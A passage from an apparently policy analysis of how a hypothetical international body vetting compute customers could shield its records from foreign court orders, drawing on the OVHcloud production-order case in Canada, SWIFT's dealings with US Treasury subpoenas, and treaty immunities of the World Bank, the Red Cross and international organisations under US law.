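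The judge still had discretion to cancel the order. She wrote that she had to "balance the interests of the state and the respondent", as quoted in Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*, and decided that national security outweighed comity with France.

### Fraser's criticism

Fraser thinks *Brecknell* was wrong and that Perkins-McVey stretched it further. Canadian law has no effect abroad unless Parliament clearly provides for it, and the Criminal Code specifies only that production orders have effect throughout Canada. Craigslist had also offered to obey an order, whereas OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. Fraser adds that companies in a corporate group are separate legal persons, and that a website describing "our" data centers is marketing and proves nothing about who controls the records.

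His objection to the treatment of the blocking statute is broader. A law remains binding even if prosecutors seldom use it, and Canada was ordering OVHcloud, an innocent third party, to commit an offence in France. If a Canadian judge can disregard a French statute, Canada will have little ground to complain when a French or Chinese court orders a company in Toronto to break Canadian law.

The best reply starts from the reasoning in *Brecknell*, which rests on the business Craigslist did in British Columbia rather than on its offer to cooperate. A company that earns money from Canadians can fairly expect Canadian investigators to ask it for evidence. If corporate structure settled the matter, any cloud company could avoid production orders by keeping its customer records with a foreign parent. The reciprocity argument is also hard to limit to France, because China's Data Security Law is a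 blocking statute too. A judge who deferred to the French law simply because it existed would find it hard to explain why the Chinese one deserved less respect.

This reply is a good defence of the court's power to make the order. It is a much weaker justification for using that power against a company that had already preserved the data, when a friendly government had promised to deliver the same data quickly. Fraser's argument that the order was unnecessary is more persuasive.

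### Criminal charges in 2026

Perkins-McVey gave OVHcloud until 27 October 2025 to produce the data. At the end of October, the company asked the Ontario Superior Court to review her decision and to suspend the order in the meantime. Its lawyers argued that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm before a higher court could hear the case. No result of that review, or of any later appeal, had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

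On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with the production order and with obstruction of justice. Both intend to contest the charges. Failing to comply carries a fine of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars. A "lawful excuse" is a defence to that charge, so the trial court may have to consider the French statute again.

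Canadian police may get a milder way to obtain such records. Parliament of Canada's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026), a bill that the House of Commons passed on 18 June, would let a judge authorise police to ask a foreign online company for subscriber information or transmission data. Belfiore reported in *Après le Royaume-Uni, les Big tech s'attaquent au Canada* (2026) that the bill was still not law in mid-November. The bill gives Fraser some support, since police would have less need for permission to ask for records if they could already order companies to produce them. It would not solve OVHcloud's problem by itself, because the French statute also forbids voluntary answers unless a treaty or another law allows them.

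### If the vetting body were in Paris

Suppose a vetting body in Paris had a Toronto subsidiary and checked customers for Canadian compute providers. On Perkins-McVey's reasoning, a Canadian judge could issue a production order to both the body and its subsidiary. Closing the Toronto office would probably not end the court's jurisdiction, because the fees from Canadian providers could be enough to give the body a virtual presence in Canada. The closure would, however, make the order harder to enforce, since the body would have no staff in Canada to question or property there to seize.

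The body could avoid Canadian jurisdiction more reliably by refusing Canadian business. But if it refused business from many countries, it could no longer add up the orders that a customer had split among providers around the world.

If the vetting body kept the subsidiary, the Toronto staff should have no access to files in Paris and should not get them for the police as a favour, even when the request seems harmless. OVHcloud's help with one German IP address became evidence against the company. The Paris office should answer every such request itself and direct the police to the treaty.

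The French statute would cover much of the company information that the GDPR leaves out. But for a foreign court to give the statute weight, France would have to show it was prepared to prosecute the body it had invited to Paris. Switzerland, which also restricts foreign evidence-gathering, went further in the Marc Rich case by seizing the documents, and even that did not stop the American fines.

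The statute might also interfere with the body's ordinary work. If the body reported that a customer's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, it would be sharing commercial information that the US Commerce Department might use as evidence in a licensing or enforcement case. Before sending such reports, the body would want France and the United States to sign an agreement permitting them. The agreement could also require the department to send any request for a file through the French authorities, which would protect the body better than the threat of a €90,000 fine.

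## SWIFT: a multinational cooperative under American subpoena

OVHcloud is a French company, and the French government was the one that took its side. A vetting body owned by companies from many countries might hope for wider support. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is owned that way. It carries payment instructions between banks in about 200 countries, and in 2001 the US government began ordering it to hand them over.

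### A Belgian cooperative with a data center in Virginia

A consortium of international banks founded SWIFT in 1973. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, headquartered near Brussels and owned by banks that use it. These banks elect its board, and those that pay more in fees have more votes. The central banks of the leading industrial countries oversee SWIFT, with the National Bank of Belgium in the lead. They rely on persuasion because they have no power to fine SWIFT or make it change its practices, according to *The International Dimension of the SWIFT Affair*, a study published by the Graduate Institute in Geneva.

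SWIFT holds no money, but its messages typically show who is paying whom and through which accounts. Until the end of 2009 it kept every message for 124 days in two data centers, one in the Netherlands and one in Culpeper, Virginia. Each center held a full copy so the network could continue if the other failed. A payment from Milan to Madrid therefore left a record in Virginia, even if no American was involved.

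The Virginia center belonged to a branch that was not a separate legal entity from the Belgian company, as SWIFT (2006) told Belgium's privacy regulator. A subpoena served on the branch was therefore an order to SWIFT itself, and the records were already in the United States. SWIFT could not argue that the records were abroad, as Microsoft did about emails in Dublin, or that its parent company was outside the court's reach, as OVHcloud did. It also had no treaty immunity like the World Bank's.

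### The Treasury's subpoenas

American officials first asked SWIFT for access in 1998, after the bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. SWIFT refused, saying that the officials could get the records more efficiently from the banks concerned, that it had no technical means of searching messages in its data centers, and that some of the events were too old for its 124-day archive. It did not have to give way, apparently because no binding order followed. The Geneva study also cites a press report that the CIA found a secret way into the network in the late 1990s.

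After 11 September 2001, the CIA wanted to expand covert access to SWIFT's records, but the Treasury Department successfully argued for a legal basis. President Bush had declared a national emergency over terrorism, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the government demand information connected with such an emergency. The Treasury's sanctions office could therefore issue subpoenas without asking a judge. A president could use the same act to obtain a vetting body's files. In August 2023, President Biden declared an emergency under the act over Chinese advances in sensitive technologies, including AI.

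American law gives bank customers some privacy rights, but the Treasury's lawyers concluded that these did not apply to SWIFT because it was a messaging service, not a bank. The same reasoning could apply to a vetting body, which would not be a bank either.

The subpoenas arrived about once a month, and each specified which messages SWIFT had to copy to the Treasury. The first covered everything SWIFT held for a certain period, and later ones selected messages by date and by country of origin or destination. The Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) describes the subpoenas as "non-individualised and mass requests". The copies went into a separate store, which the commission called a black box. Analysts searched it for the names and accounts of terrorism suspects, and could open the messages that matched.

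SWIFT could not search its own archive, which had been a reason for refusing in 1998. This probably also helps explain why the transfers were so large, because an organisation that cannot find one customer's records can comply only by handing over everyone's. A vetting body should therefore organise its files so that it can retrieve one customer's records without exposing the rest.

SWIFT's chief executive and board decided in 2001 to comply with the Treasury's subpoenas. SWIFT later said that its outside lawyers thought a court challenge was very unlikely to succeed, and that losing would almost certainly have given the Treasury the data without the limits SWIFT had negotiated. The advice was plausible, given how American judges have treated banks that resist subpoenas, but no court ever ruled on the Treasury's demands. SWIFT told the central banks that oversee it about the subpoenas but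 did not tell its customers.

### The safeguards SWIFT negotiated

The Treasury promised from the start to use the messages only for terrorism investigations. SWIFT (2007) lists tax evasion, money laundering and economic espionage among the prohibited purposes. Each search had to be based on some existing evidence of a link to terrorism, and the system logged every search.

In 2002, when the programme no longer looked temporary, SWIFT asked for an independent audit of the searches. The Treasury gave the job to Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that earned most of its revenue from military and intelligence contracts and had a former CIA director among its vice presidents. Its audits are therefore weak evidence that the government kept its promises.

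SWIFT's managers began to discuss pulling out in late 2003. The administration invited executives and board members to Washington, where they met Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and FBI director Robert Mueller. SWIFT agreed to continue in return for further assurances. A written agreement in February 2004 narrowed the definition of terrorism and tightened the confidentiality of search results. It also committed the Treasury not to reveal that the data came from SWIFT, a promise that protected the company's reputation more than its customers' privacy.

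From April 2004, two SWIFT employees could attend the searches. According to the Geneva study, this probably achieved little, because they had access to neither the search software nor the results. SWIFT said in 2007 that its on-site auditors reviewed every query. Both accounts could be accurate if the auditors saw the stated reason for each search but not the results. SWIFT also claimed to have "virtual control of the entire end-to-end process", which is hard to accept because the Treasury held the copies and ran the software.

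### The 2006 disclosure and the Belgian regulator

American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. Three months later the Belgian Privacy Commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian privacy law, which then implemented the directive that preceded the GDPR. SWIFT had sent data in bulk and in secret, without independent supervision or adequate protection in the United States.

The legal dispute was over whether SWIFT was a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data and has most of the legal duties, or a "processor", which acts on someone else's instructions. SWIFT compared itself to a carrier, arguing that the banks decided what to send and that the subpoenas left it no choice about what to give the Treasury. The regulator replied that SWIFT had made all the important decisions about the transfers without informing its 7,800 clients.

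The regulator treated SWIFT's dealings with the Treasury partly as evidence that SWIFT made its own decisions. SWIFT complained that it was being criticised for having obtained protections, but that does not explain why it did not inform European privacy authorities for almost five years. The regulator accepted that American and European law conflicted. Its main practical criticism was that SWIFT should have reported the conflict at once so that governments could negotiate a solution.

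In November 2006 the Article 29 Working Party, made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, reached the same conclusion and called for an immediate end to the breaches, according to EDRi's *Article 29 Working Party expressed its opinion in the SWIFT case*. The Belgian regulator could not give SWIFT a binding order and referred the case to the public prosecutor, who decided in December not to act. The Belgian government did not try to end American access. Its prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, accepted the need for such searches and called for EU talks with Washington on better privacy guarantees, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*.

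Customers had no more success in American courts. Two sued SWIFT in 2006, but a federal judge in Virginia dismissed the case the next year because they could not show that the programme had targeted their own records. The Treasury had also said it would invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court.

In December 2008 the Belgian regulator closed its inquiry with a much more favourable report, which found that SWIFT complied with Belgian law. The regulator now took account of UN Security Council resolutions on terrorist financing, but the Geneva study gives more weight to what SWIFT had done since the disclosure, including its decision to build a data center in Switzerland. The 2008 report is therefore better evidence about the reformed arrangements than about the first five years of secret transfers.

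### Moving European messages out of Virginia

SWIFT's board approved a new network design in 2007. SWIFT added the Swiss center in 2009 and divided the network into a European zone and a transatlantic zone from January 2010. Messages between European banks then stayed in the Dutch and Swiss centers, but SWIFT kept copies of messages between European and American banks in Virginia, where the Treasury could still subpoena them.

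The Treasury no longer had access in the United States to messages between European banks. Its lawyers might have argued that SWIFT still had possession, custody or control of the European copies, because the American branch and the Belgian company were one legal person. But the Treasury would then have been ordering a European company to break European law by exporting European data, while the programme depended on European governments' cooperation. The United States negotiated with the EU instead.

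EU ministers authorised an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, and it was signed the same day. The next day the Lisbon Treaty took effect and gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. Parliament used it on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, and the EU then ended the agreement's provisional application (European Commission, 2010). Many MEPs objected to the bulk transfers and to the lack of remedies for Europeans.

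For about seven months, the Treasury received no messages that SWIFT stored only in Europe. This was the closest the EU came to refusing, and Parliament made the decision, not SWIFT. SWIFT wanted governments to resolve the conflict. European security services wanted the programme to continue because the Treasury shared its leads with them. Parliament approved a revised agreement in July 2010, and it took effect on 1 August.

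The US Treasury still serves its orders on SWIFT in the United States under American law, but the *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) requires it to send a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request clearly identifies the data, shows why the data is needed and is as narrow as possible. The Treasury may not request data about payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, the common system for euro transfers. Once Europol approves the request, the order becomes binding in the EU too.

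SWIFT then sends the data and keeps a log. The agreement treats SWIFT as having met all its obligations under EU law for the transfer, which removes the conflict that the Belgian regulator identified in 2006. Within five years, the Treasury must delete any messages it has not extracted in a search. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can block searches that break the rules.

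After the relocation, the United States thus continued to get access to the records. European institutions gained a say over that access, but American orders also gained a legal force in Europe that they had lacked. A vetting body that moved its files from Virginia to Geneva might get a similar result if the Swiss government wanted good relations with the United States, or wanted to see the files itself.

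### What later reviews found

Europol's independence was an early concern, because it receives leads from the programme it is supposed to check. When its data protection supervisors inspected the first written requests in November 2010, they found them too general for a proper check, yet Europol had approved all of them.

The European Commission's sixth review, *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), is more favourable. Between December 2018 and November 2021, Europol checked 33 requests in an average of two days and did not have to ask for more information. American analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers, three chosen by SWIFT and one by the Commission, looked at every search, questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad.

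The overseers blocked about one search in 260, so they do use their power to block searches, a power the two SWIFT employees of 2004 may not have had. The rate doesn't show whether they block enough. The reviewers examined 20 searches themselves and found no breach, though officials withheld some classified details.

The reviewers also found that the Treasury had kept some messages beyond five years, in a copy made while moving its storage. The Treasury discovered this in September 2020 and deleted the copy, which analysts could not search, a week later. Messages that an analyst opens for a few seconds and does not use count as extracted, so the five-year limit does not apply to them, and the reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete them. The Treasury will not publish how many messages it receives because, it says, terrorists could work out which kinds of payment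 to avoid.

European governments and Europol made 508 requests for searches in those three years, up from 15 in the first six months of the agreement, and almost half of all leads went to Europol. This makes the EU unlikely to end the agreement, although either side can do so with six months' notice.

Since 2015 the agreement has renewed automatically each year. Either side can stop this by objecting in advance, but neither is known to have done so. Propp reported that Andrea Jelinek, then chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked in December 2020 for a review of the whole agreement and called the five-year storage "very problematic". The European Commission (2026) now plans an EU Financial Data Retrieval System. If that system let Europeans search the messages themselves, fewer messages might need to go to Washington, but the Commission has not proposed ending the American programme.

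### Iranian banks and the threat of sanctions

The subpoenas were for SWIFT's records. In 2012 and 2018 the United States also used the threat of sanctions to press SWIFT over whom it served. Sanctions can freeze a target's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it.

In early 2012 American politicians wanted to cut Iranian banks off from international payments because of Iran's nuclear programme. In February a Senate committee approved a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving them. SWIFT had never disconnected a country's banks in this way, and it waited for a legal instruction from Europe. In March the EU banned financial messaging companies from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected those banks two days later.

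Congress enacted a version of the threat that August. The law covers anyone who provides messaging services to blacklisted Iranian banks or knowingly helps those banks get access, which is broad enough to worry SWIFT's directors and the banks that employ them. But in 2012 SWIFT could truthfully say it was obeying the law where it was based.

That explanation no longer applied six years later. Most of the Iranian banks had returned to the network in 2016 under the nuclear agreement with Iran. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions in stages. The EU wanted to preserve the agreement, so in August it extended its blocking statute to these sanctions. The statute forbids European companies to comply with them without the Commission's permission.

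Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury secretary, warned in early November that SWIFT could face sanctions if it served the blacklisted banks. On 5 November, the day the last of the American sanctions returned, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks. It called the step regrettable and said it was acting in the interest of the stability of the global financial system, without mentioning the American threat. SWIFT may have chosen that wording to avoid admitting a breach of the EU statute. Belgium imposed no publicly known penalty.

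The 2018 case is more worrying for a vetting body than the subpoenas. SWIFT complied with the American demand within days, even though its host state and the EU opposed the demand and a European law prohibited compliance. Moving its servers to Switzerland had made no difference, because the United States was threatening SWIFT's access to the American financial system and the people and banks behind SWIFT. The United States has since sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court.

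### What ownership by many banks achieved

SWIFT had unusual bargaining power because the Treasury had no other source for so many payment records, and because SWIFT's owners included banks whose cooperation the American authorities needed in other matters. SWIFT put its own staff in the room where officials ran their searches, and its talk of withdrawal brought the head of the Federal Reserve to a meeting. A small company that received a subpoena in 2001 could hardly have done either. Europe accounted for about 69 percent of SWIFT's traffic, which gave the company a commercial reason to satisfy European regulators and to pay for another data center.

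None of this let SWIFT refuse a binding American order. The safeguards also came late. SWIFT's observers arrived more than two years after the first transfers, and a European agency first checked a request almost nine years after them. Newspapers did more than SWIFT's owners to bring about the relocation and the 2010 agreement, since both came after the press disclosed the transfers.

A vetting body would start with less power than SWIFT. The US government could obtain SWIFT's data only with SWIFT's help, but if a vetting body refused its demands, the government could ignore the body's conclusions and make compute providers check customers themselves. The body might also be weaker if compute providers owned it. They need American chips and export licences as much as SWIFT's banks need dollars, so threatening a few large members could persuade the board to comply.

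The body would therefore have its best chance to negotiate before it accepted its first file, while the United States still wanted something from it. An agreement modelled on the 2010 one could require the Commerce Department to name a customer, give its reasons and pass an outside check before seeing any evidence. It could also rule out bulk requests, because the body would be able to find individual files. The outside checker should have no use for the files itself, which would exclude an agency like Europol.

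Such an agreement would protect some customers better than others. Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury generally needs a member state's consent before it passes information about an EU citizen or resident to a third country. Other people have no equivalent protection, although most of the searches involve neither the EU nor its residents. Chinese companies would be in the same position if the United States and a European host state agreed on rules for the companies' files without China.

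## The World Bank and the Red Cross: records protected by treaty

In December 2014 a judge in Toronto ordered the World Bank to produce files from one of its corruption investigations. The bank appealed and won, although Canadian courts rarely let companies withhold records kept abroad. The bank relied on a promise that Canada had made in a treaty and written into its own law, whereas OVHcloud relied on a French law, which a Canadian judge could weigh and set aside.

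### Immunity and inviolability

States have immunity in each other's courts because they are legal equals. Two Red Cross lawyers, Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), explain in *Inviolability in the digital era* that international organisations have it for a more practical reason. Governments give an organisation a task and want it to work without interference from any one of them. The organisation has no territory or police, so it has to keep its offices and servers in some country and rely on that country not to interfere with them.

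The usual model for such treaties is the 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations, which 162 states have joined. It makes the UN's archives inviolable "wherever located" and protects the UN's property from search, confiscation and other interference. Later organisations have mostly copied its wording, according to the international lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias in the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021).

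Inviolability protects the organisation's archives even when no one has started legal proceedings, while immunity from legal process matters only once someone has. If the host state's intelligence agency hacked the organisation's servers and copied its files, it would violate the archives even though there would be no proceedings for immunity to block. Because the host also has a duty of protection, its police could not ignore a burglary at the organisation's office.

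A vetting body would need both immunity, which would let it refuse a subpoena, and inviolability, which would make it unlawful for the host country's police to seize its files.

### The Padma Bridge investigation

The World Bank had agreed to help finance the Padma Multipurpose Bridge, a $2.9 billion project in Bangladesh. In 2011 the bank's investigation unit, the Integrity Vice Presidency, received emails alleging corruption in the award of a contract to supervise the construction. The emails concerned employees of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company bidding for the contract. The unit gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police the informants' emails, its own reports and other documents, according to the case summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2016).

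A police sergeant relied largely on this material when applying for permission to intercept the suspects' communications. Prosecutors then charged three former SNC-Lavalin employees and a representative of a Bangladeshi official with conspiring to bribe officials in Bangladesh.

The four defendants wanted the court to exclude the intercepted conversations, so they had to show that the police had lacked proper grounds for the wiretaps. The sergeant had made no handwritten notes, and a computer problem had destroyed his emails from the investigation, though the police recovered many from other sources. The defendants therefore asked for the World Bank's records and for subpoenas requiring two of its investigators to testify.

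The World Bank's founding treaties make its archives inviolable and give its staff immunity from legal process for their official acts. Justice Ian Nordheimer nevertheless ordered the bank to produce documents for the court to review. He found that the bank had waived its protection by taking part in the police investigation. He was also not persuaded that working files were "archives", and he thought "inviolable" ruled out search and confiscation but not an order to produce documents for inspection.

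### Why sharing some files did not expose the rest

The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected all three reasons in April 2016. It held that a World Bank organisation's archives are its entire collection of stored documents, and that inviolability protects them from compelled production as well as search and seizure. The investigation unit operated independently, but its papers were still part of the archives.

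The court also held that the bank could not waive the inviolability of its archives at all, so handing over some documents did not remove protection from the rest. The bank could waive its employees' immunity, but only expressly. The court was concerned that if cooperation alone could count as a waiver, courts in different member states might disagree about when it did, and organisations would have a reason to stop helping the police. The law firm Bennett Jones, in *Supreme Court Sustains Protections for World Bank Information Sharing* (2016), thought the risk of discouraging cooperation particularly influenced the judges.

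The bank also did not have to prove that it needed the protection in this case. The member states had listed specific immunities in advance, and the court refused to add a necessity test that the treaties did not contain. A vetting body would want the same kind of list. If its treaty granted only the immunities "necessary for its functions", it might have to argue each time that a particular shareholder list was essential to its work.

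The World Bank's arrangement with the RCMP resembles the one a vetting body would have with regulators, except that the bank gave the police evidence and the body would give only conclusions. This difference matters because the court's ruling does not protect copies sent outside the organisation. Such copies are no longer part of its archives, according to the summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016). The emails the RCMP held had therefore lost their protection, though the originals in the bank's files were still protected.

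If the body told the US Commerce Department only that a customer's parent company was headquartered in Shenzhen, the department would hold a single unprotected statement. If the body attached the ownership papers to persuade a sceptical official, anyone with a legal claim on the department's records could try to obtain those papers.

The World Bank would probably have won even without its immunities, because the court held that the wiretaps' legality depended on what the sergeant knew or should have known, and he had not consulted the files the defendants wanted. But the judges dealt with immunity first and at length, and their reasoning applies to any organisation whose treaty has similar wording.

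### The cost to defendants

An organisation that can start a prosecution and then withhold its files has a power few accusers have. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which intervened in the case, argued that the World Bank had offered to help the prosecution and should not be able to keep its files from the defendants merely by asserting immunity (BCCLA 2016). The law firm Gowling WLG warned in *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016) that people charged after an investigation by such an organisation were unlikely to see the details of the investigation, which could make its fairness much harder to challenge.

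Another law firm, Steptoe, would have preferred a qualified immunity that depended on the officials' good faith, with a clear rule on waiver when the bank deliberately gives information to a government. It also suggested that American courts might see constitutional problems if prosecutors used the bank's material as direct evidence. Steptoe's approach would be fairer to defendants, but an organisation that reported a crime could not know in advance which files it was exposing.

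Canadian judges can act when missing evidence makes a trial unfair, and the Supreme Court suggested that they might do the same when evidence is withheld under an immunity. The defendants did not need that remedy. In January 2017 Nordheimer excluded the wiretap evidence after finding that the information behind the wiretap applications was little more than gossip and rumour. Prosecutors had already dropped the case against one defendant, and Nordheimer acquitted the other three in February.

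The acquittals show that a court can protect a defendant by refusing to let the prosecution rely on what an international organisation supplied, without opening the organisation's archives. They do not prove that the informants were wrong, because the prosecution gave up without presenting its evidence.

A compute customer would often have no trial in which to ask for this. If the vetting body wrongly reported that a Singapore company had a Chinese parent, the company might lose its chips, and immunity would stop the company from suing the body. Anyone who gives the body immunity should therefore insist on an internal appeal to people who can read the whole file and overrule the analysts.

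### The Red Cross agreement with Luxembourg

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners of war, traces missing people and talks privately with armies and armed groups about how they treat civilians. Its files could get people killed if they were exposed. In January 2022 it disclosed that hackers had accessed data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families. On 1 June 2022 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg that covers an office and a data center there, and the treaty took effect on 5 September 2023.

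The full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), the bill the government sent to Luxembourg's parliament for approval. Older agreements protect "premises" and "archives" and leave lawyers to argue about servers. This one has three definitions that settle most of the argument:

- The "data centre" is the part of a facility in Luxembourg that the ICRC leases from the government or rents from a local company.
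- "Data and information systems" covers software as well as the data that the ICRC stores and processes.
- "Equipment and licences" covers servers, racks, cabling and network devices, and also virtual machines and virtual private networks, which exist only as software.

The first definition would be especially useful to a vetting body, which could hardly afford to build its own data center. The ICRC can rent a few racks in a commercial building, and Luxembourg's police may not enter the space it rents without permission. The police can presume permission in a fire or similar emergency, since the building also houses other customers' servers.

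Data on a shared cloud service is a harder case, because the ICRC's files may sit on the same machine as another customer's. Raab-Gray and Marelli think the provider's building would probably not count as the ICRC's premises, but the data would remain part of its archives as long as the ICRC could still open, change and delete it or control who had access. The agreement protects data that the ICRC uses or owns "wherever located", which supports their second point.

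### What Luxembourg promised

Luxembourg may not search or seize the archives, interfere with them "by cyber means", or intercept the ICRC's communications, including data passing through the country's networks. Its authorities must keep the ICRC's documents confidential and may not allow anyone to use them in legal proceedings without the ICRC's written consent. That protection would matter to a vetting body that sometimes had to write to its host government about a customer.

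The agreement also protects staff from being made to testify about their official work, even after they leave. The same applies to outside contractors and their employees, so a Luxembourg court could not get around the archives' protection by questioning the technician who maintains the servers.

Some of the host government's duties require it to act. If it provides the data center space, it must protect that space as well as it protects its own data centers. This duty does not cover commercial space, where the government has less control over security. The government must warn the ICRC about cyberattacks on the ICRC's systems in the country, but the agreement does not expressly require it to stop them. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, the ICRC wanted help without becoming so dependent on one government's security services that others would doubt its neutrality. A vetting body with both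 American and Chinese customers would have the same worry.

If Luxembourg makes a CLOUD Act agreement, Article 10 requires it to exclude the ICRC's data explicitly. Luxembourg's Council of State, which reviews bills before parliament votes, doubted how well this would work and warned that the commitment could complicate negotiations and harm cooperation with the EU and other countries (Conseil d'État, 2023). The EU is negotiating with the United States on behalf of all its members, so Luxembourg cannot write the exemption alone.

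The council had a more basic objection to Article 9, which lets the ICRC follow its own data protection rules, supervised by its own office and an independent commission. It questioned whether a member state could narrow an EU regulation such as the GDPR through its own treaty. The GDPR does not expressly exempt international organisations, and the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether the regulation applies to them. The council also noted that Article 9 covered staff records as well as humanitarian files.

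Parliament approved the agreement anyway, but the objection is a good one and would be stronger against a vetting body. Article 9 also classifies processing data for the ICRC's humanitarian work as serving important grounds of public interest, which the GDPR accepts as a basis for sending personal data abroad. A vetting body would want a similar clause so that it could report on named directors to the Commerce Department. A European judge would probably accept such a clause more readily for tracing missing children than for enforcing American export rules.

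Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the archives and equipment only to the ICRC's representative, which prevents a new government from cancelling the treaty in order to read the files. Six months is a short time to find another host, sign a new treaty and move, so a vetting body should ask for at least two years' notice.

### Estonia's data embassy

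Luxembourg had already tried most of this with Estonia. The Estonian government keeps many of its essential records only in digital form and wanted copies that would survive an invasion or a large cyberattack. The two countries signed an agreement in June 2017, and Estonia began moving data to a government data center in Luxembourg. Euronews reported in 2019 that people believed it to be the world's first "data embassy". A Luxembourg official, Patrick Houtsch, said then that a public cloud could not have given Estonia the same guarantees.

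The word "embassy" is slightly misleading. The preamble to the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* describes the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, as "not sufficient" for hosting data. The convention is a poor fit for a room of servers with no diplomats, so the two countries wrote new rules. Monaco signed a similar agreement in 2021, and Luxembourg's Chambre de Commerce noted that Monaco's data center would have comparable privileges without legally being an embassy.

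The ICRC agreement's definitions of data systems and equipment come from the Estonian agreement, as does the duty to protect a government-provided data center. But other states already owe Estonia immunity because it is a state. A vetting body could perhaps store its files in a friendly government's data embassy, but they might then count as that government's files, which its courts and ministers could ask to see.

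### Other countries and their cloud companies

Luxembourg's promises bind only Luxembourg, so an American prosecutor could still serve a warrant on any American cloud company that controlled the ICRC's files.

Raab-Gray and Marelli acknowledge that the official who sends the order may not know the data belongs to a protected organisation, and that if the order is secret, the organisation cannot point this out. They argue that a state that has granted inviolability may be obliged to stop other states from getting the data, but it is hard to see how Luxembourg could do that in a secret American proceeding. Even an organisation with a treaty therefore needs to hold its own encryption keys.

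Buchan and Tsagourias believe that the main protections now bind even states that have signed no treaty granting them. They argue that so many treaties repeat the same wording that it has become customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider themselves legally bound. They cite a Dutch Supreme Court ruling that an international organisation had immunity without a treaty. They also argue that any body with the features of an international organisation acquires legal personality, which all states must respect.

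This argument is reasonable for the UN, whose convention on privileges and immunities has 162 parties. It would be weak for a vetting body with five founding members, especially in an American court, where organisations normally rely on statutes. Raab-Gray and Marelli, whose employer would benefit from the argument, leave open the question of customary law.

### Papers that leave the archive

The International Tin Council was an organisation of governments in London that bought tin to support its price. It ran out of money in October 1985, leaving debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. In a lawsuit that followed between metal traders, the council tried to stop the English courts from using documents that had come from it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1987 that papers the council had supplied to outsiders or to its own member states were no longer part of its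 archives.

The second part of this ruling would matter to a vetting body with governments as members. If the body sent its board a memo about a disputed customer, each government's copy could lose its treaty protection, so board papers should never identify a customer.

Leaks can have a similar effect. Diplomatic archives are inviolable, but in 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that English judges could consider an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks had published, partly because it was already public. Even if a treaty makes it illegal for a government to hack the body, it may not stop a court from using the stolen files once they are online.

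The Tin Council cases also showed that a treaty alone may not be enough in Britain. In 1989 the House of Lords held that English courts could not enforce rights under the treaty that created the council unless Parliament had made them part of domestic law. The council's legal status in England came from a British government order. A body with an office in London would need the same kind of order and a signed headquarters agreement.

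### American immunity after *Jam*

The United States protects most international organisations through the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. The Act gives them "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments, which in 1945 was almost complete. In 1976 Congress allowed people to sue foreign governments over their commercial activities, and courts disagreed about whether the change also applied to international organisations.

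In February 2019, the Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* on whether an international organisation could be sued in American courts. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat, and local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington over pollution. The court held by seven votes to one that an international organisation's immunity changes along with that of foreign governments, so the corporation could be sued over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The villagers eventually lost because the conduct they sued over had taken place mostly in India.

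An American judge might consider a vetting body commercial if it charged compute providers a fee for each check. The D.C. Circuit relied on the 1976 law's commercial exception in 2019 when it enforced a grand jury subpoena against the unnamed company owned by a foreign state. The Supreme Court complicated that reasoning in 2023 by holding that the law does not cover criminal cases, but it did not give companies owned by foreign states a new immunity from subpoenas.

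*Jam* was about lawsuits, and it did not change a separate sentence in the 1945 act that makes organisations' archives inviolable. The justices also noted that a founding treaty can grant more immunity than the act does. A vetting body should therefore seek protection in a treaty that the United States has joined and that explicitly protects its archives.

The act is also unreliable as a protection. It applies only to organisations in which the United States participates under a treaty or an act of Congress, and only once the president has named them in an executive order. The president can withhold, limit or withdraw any of the protections by another order, and can revoke the designation if the organisation abuses them.

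Presidents have used this discretion to grant or withhold protection for records. When President Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organisation, in 1983, he withheld several protections, including the inviolability of its archives. President Obama granted them in December 2009, after Interpol's files had gone 26 years without protection under the act. A president could likewise designate a vetting body without protecting its records.

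A president could not use the 1945 act to cancel immunities that come from another source. The World Bank's founding treaty has the force of law in the United States under a separate statute. Only Congress could repeal that statute, and doing so would put the country in breach of the treaty. Immunities granted by statute are therefore considerably more durable than those granted by executive order, but much harder to get.

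### What a vetting body would have to obtain

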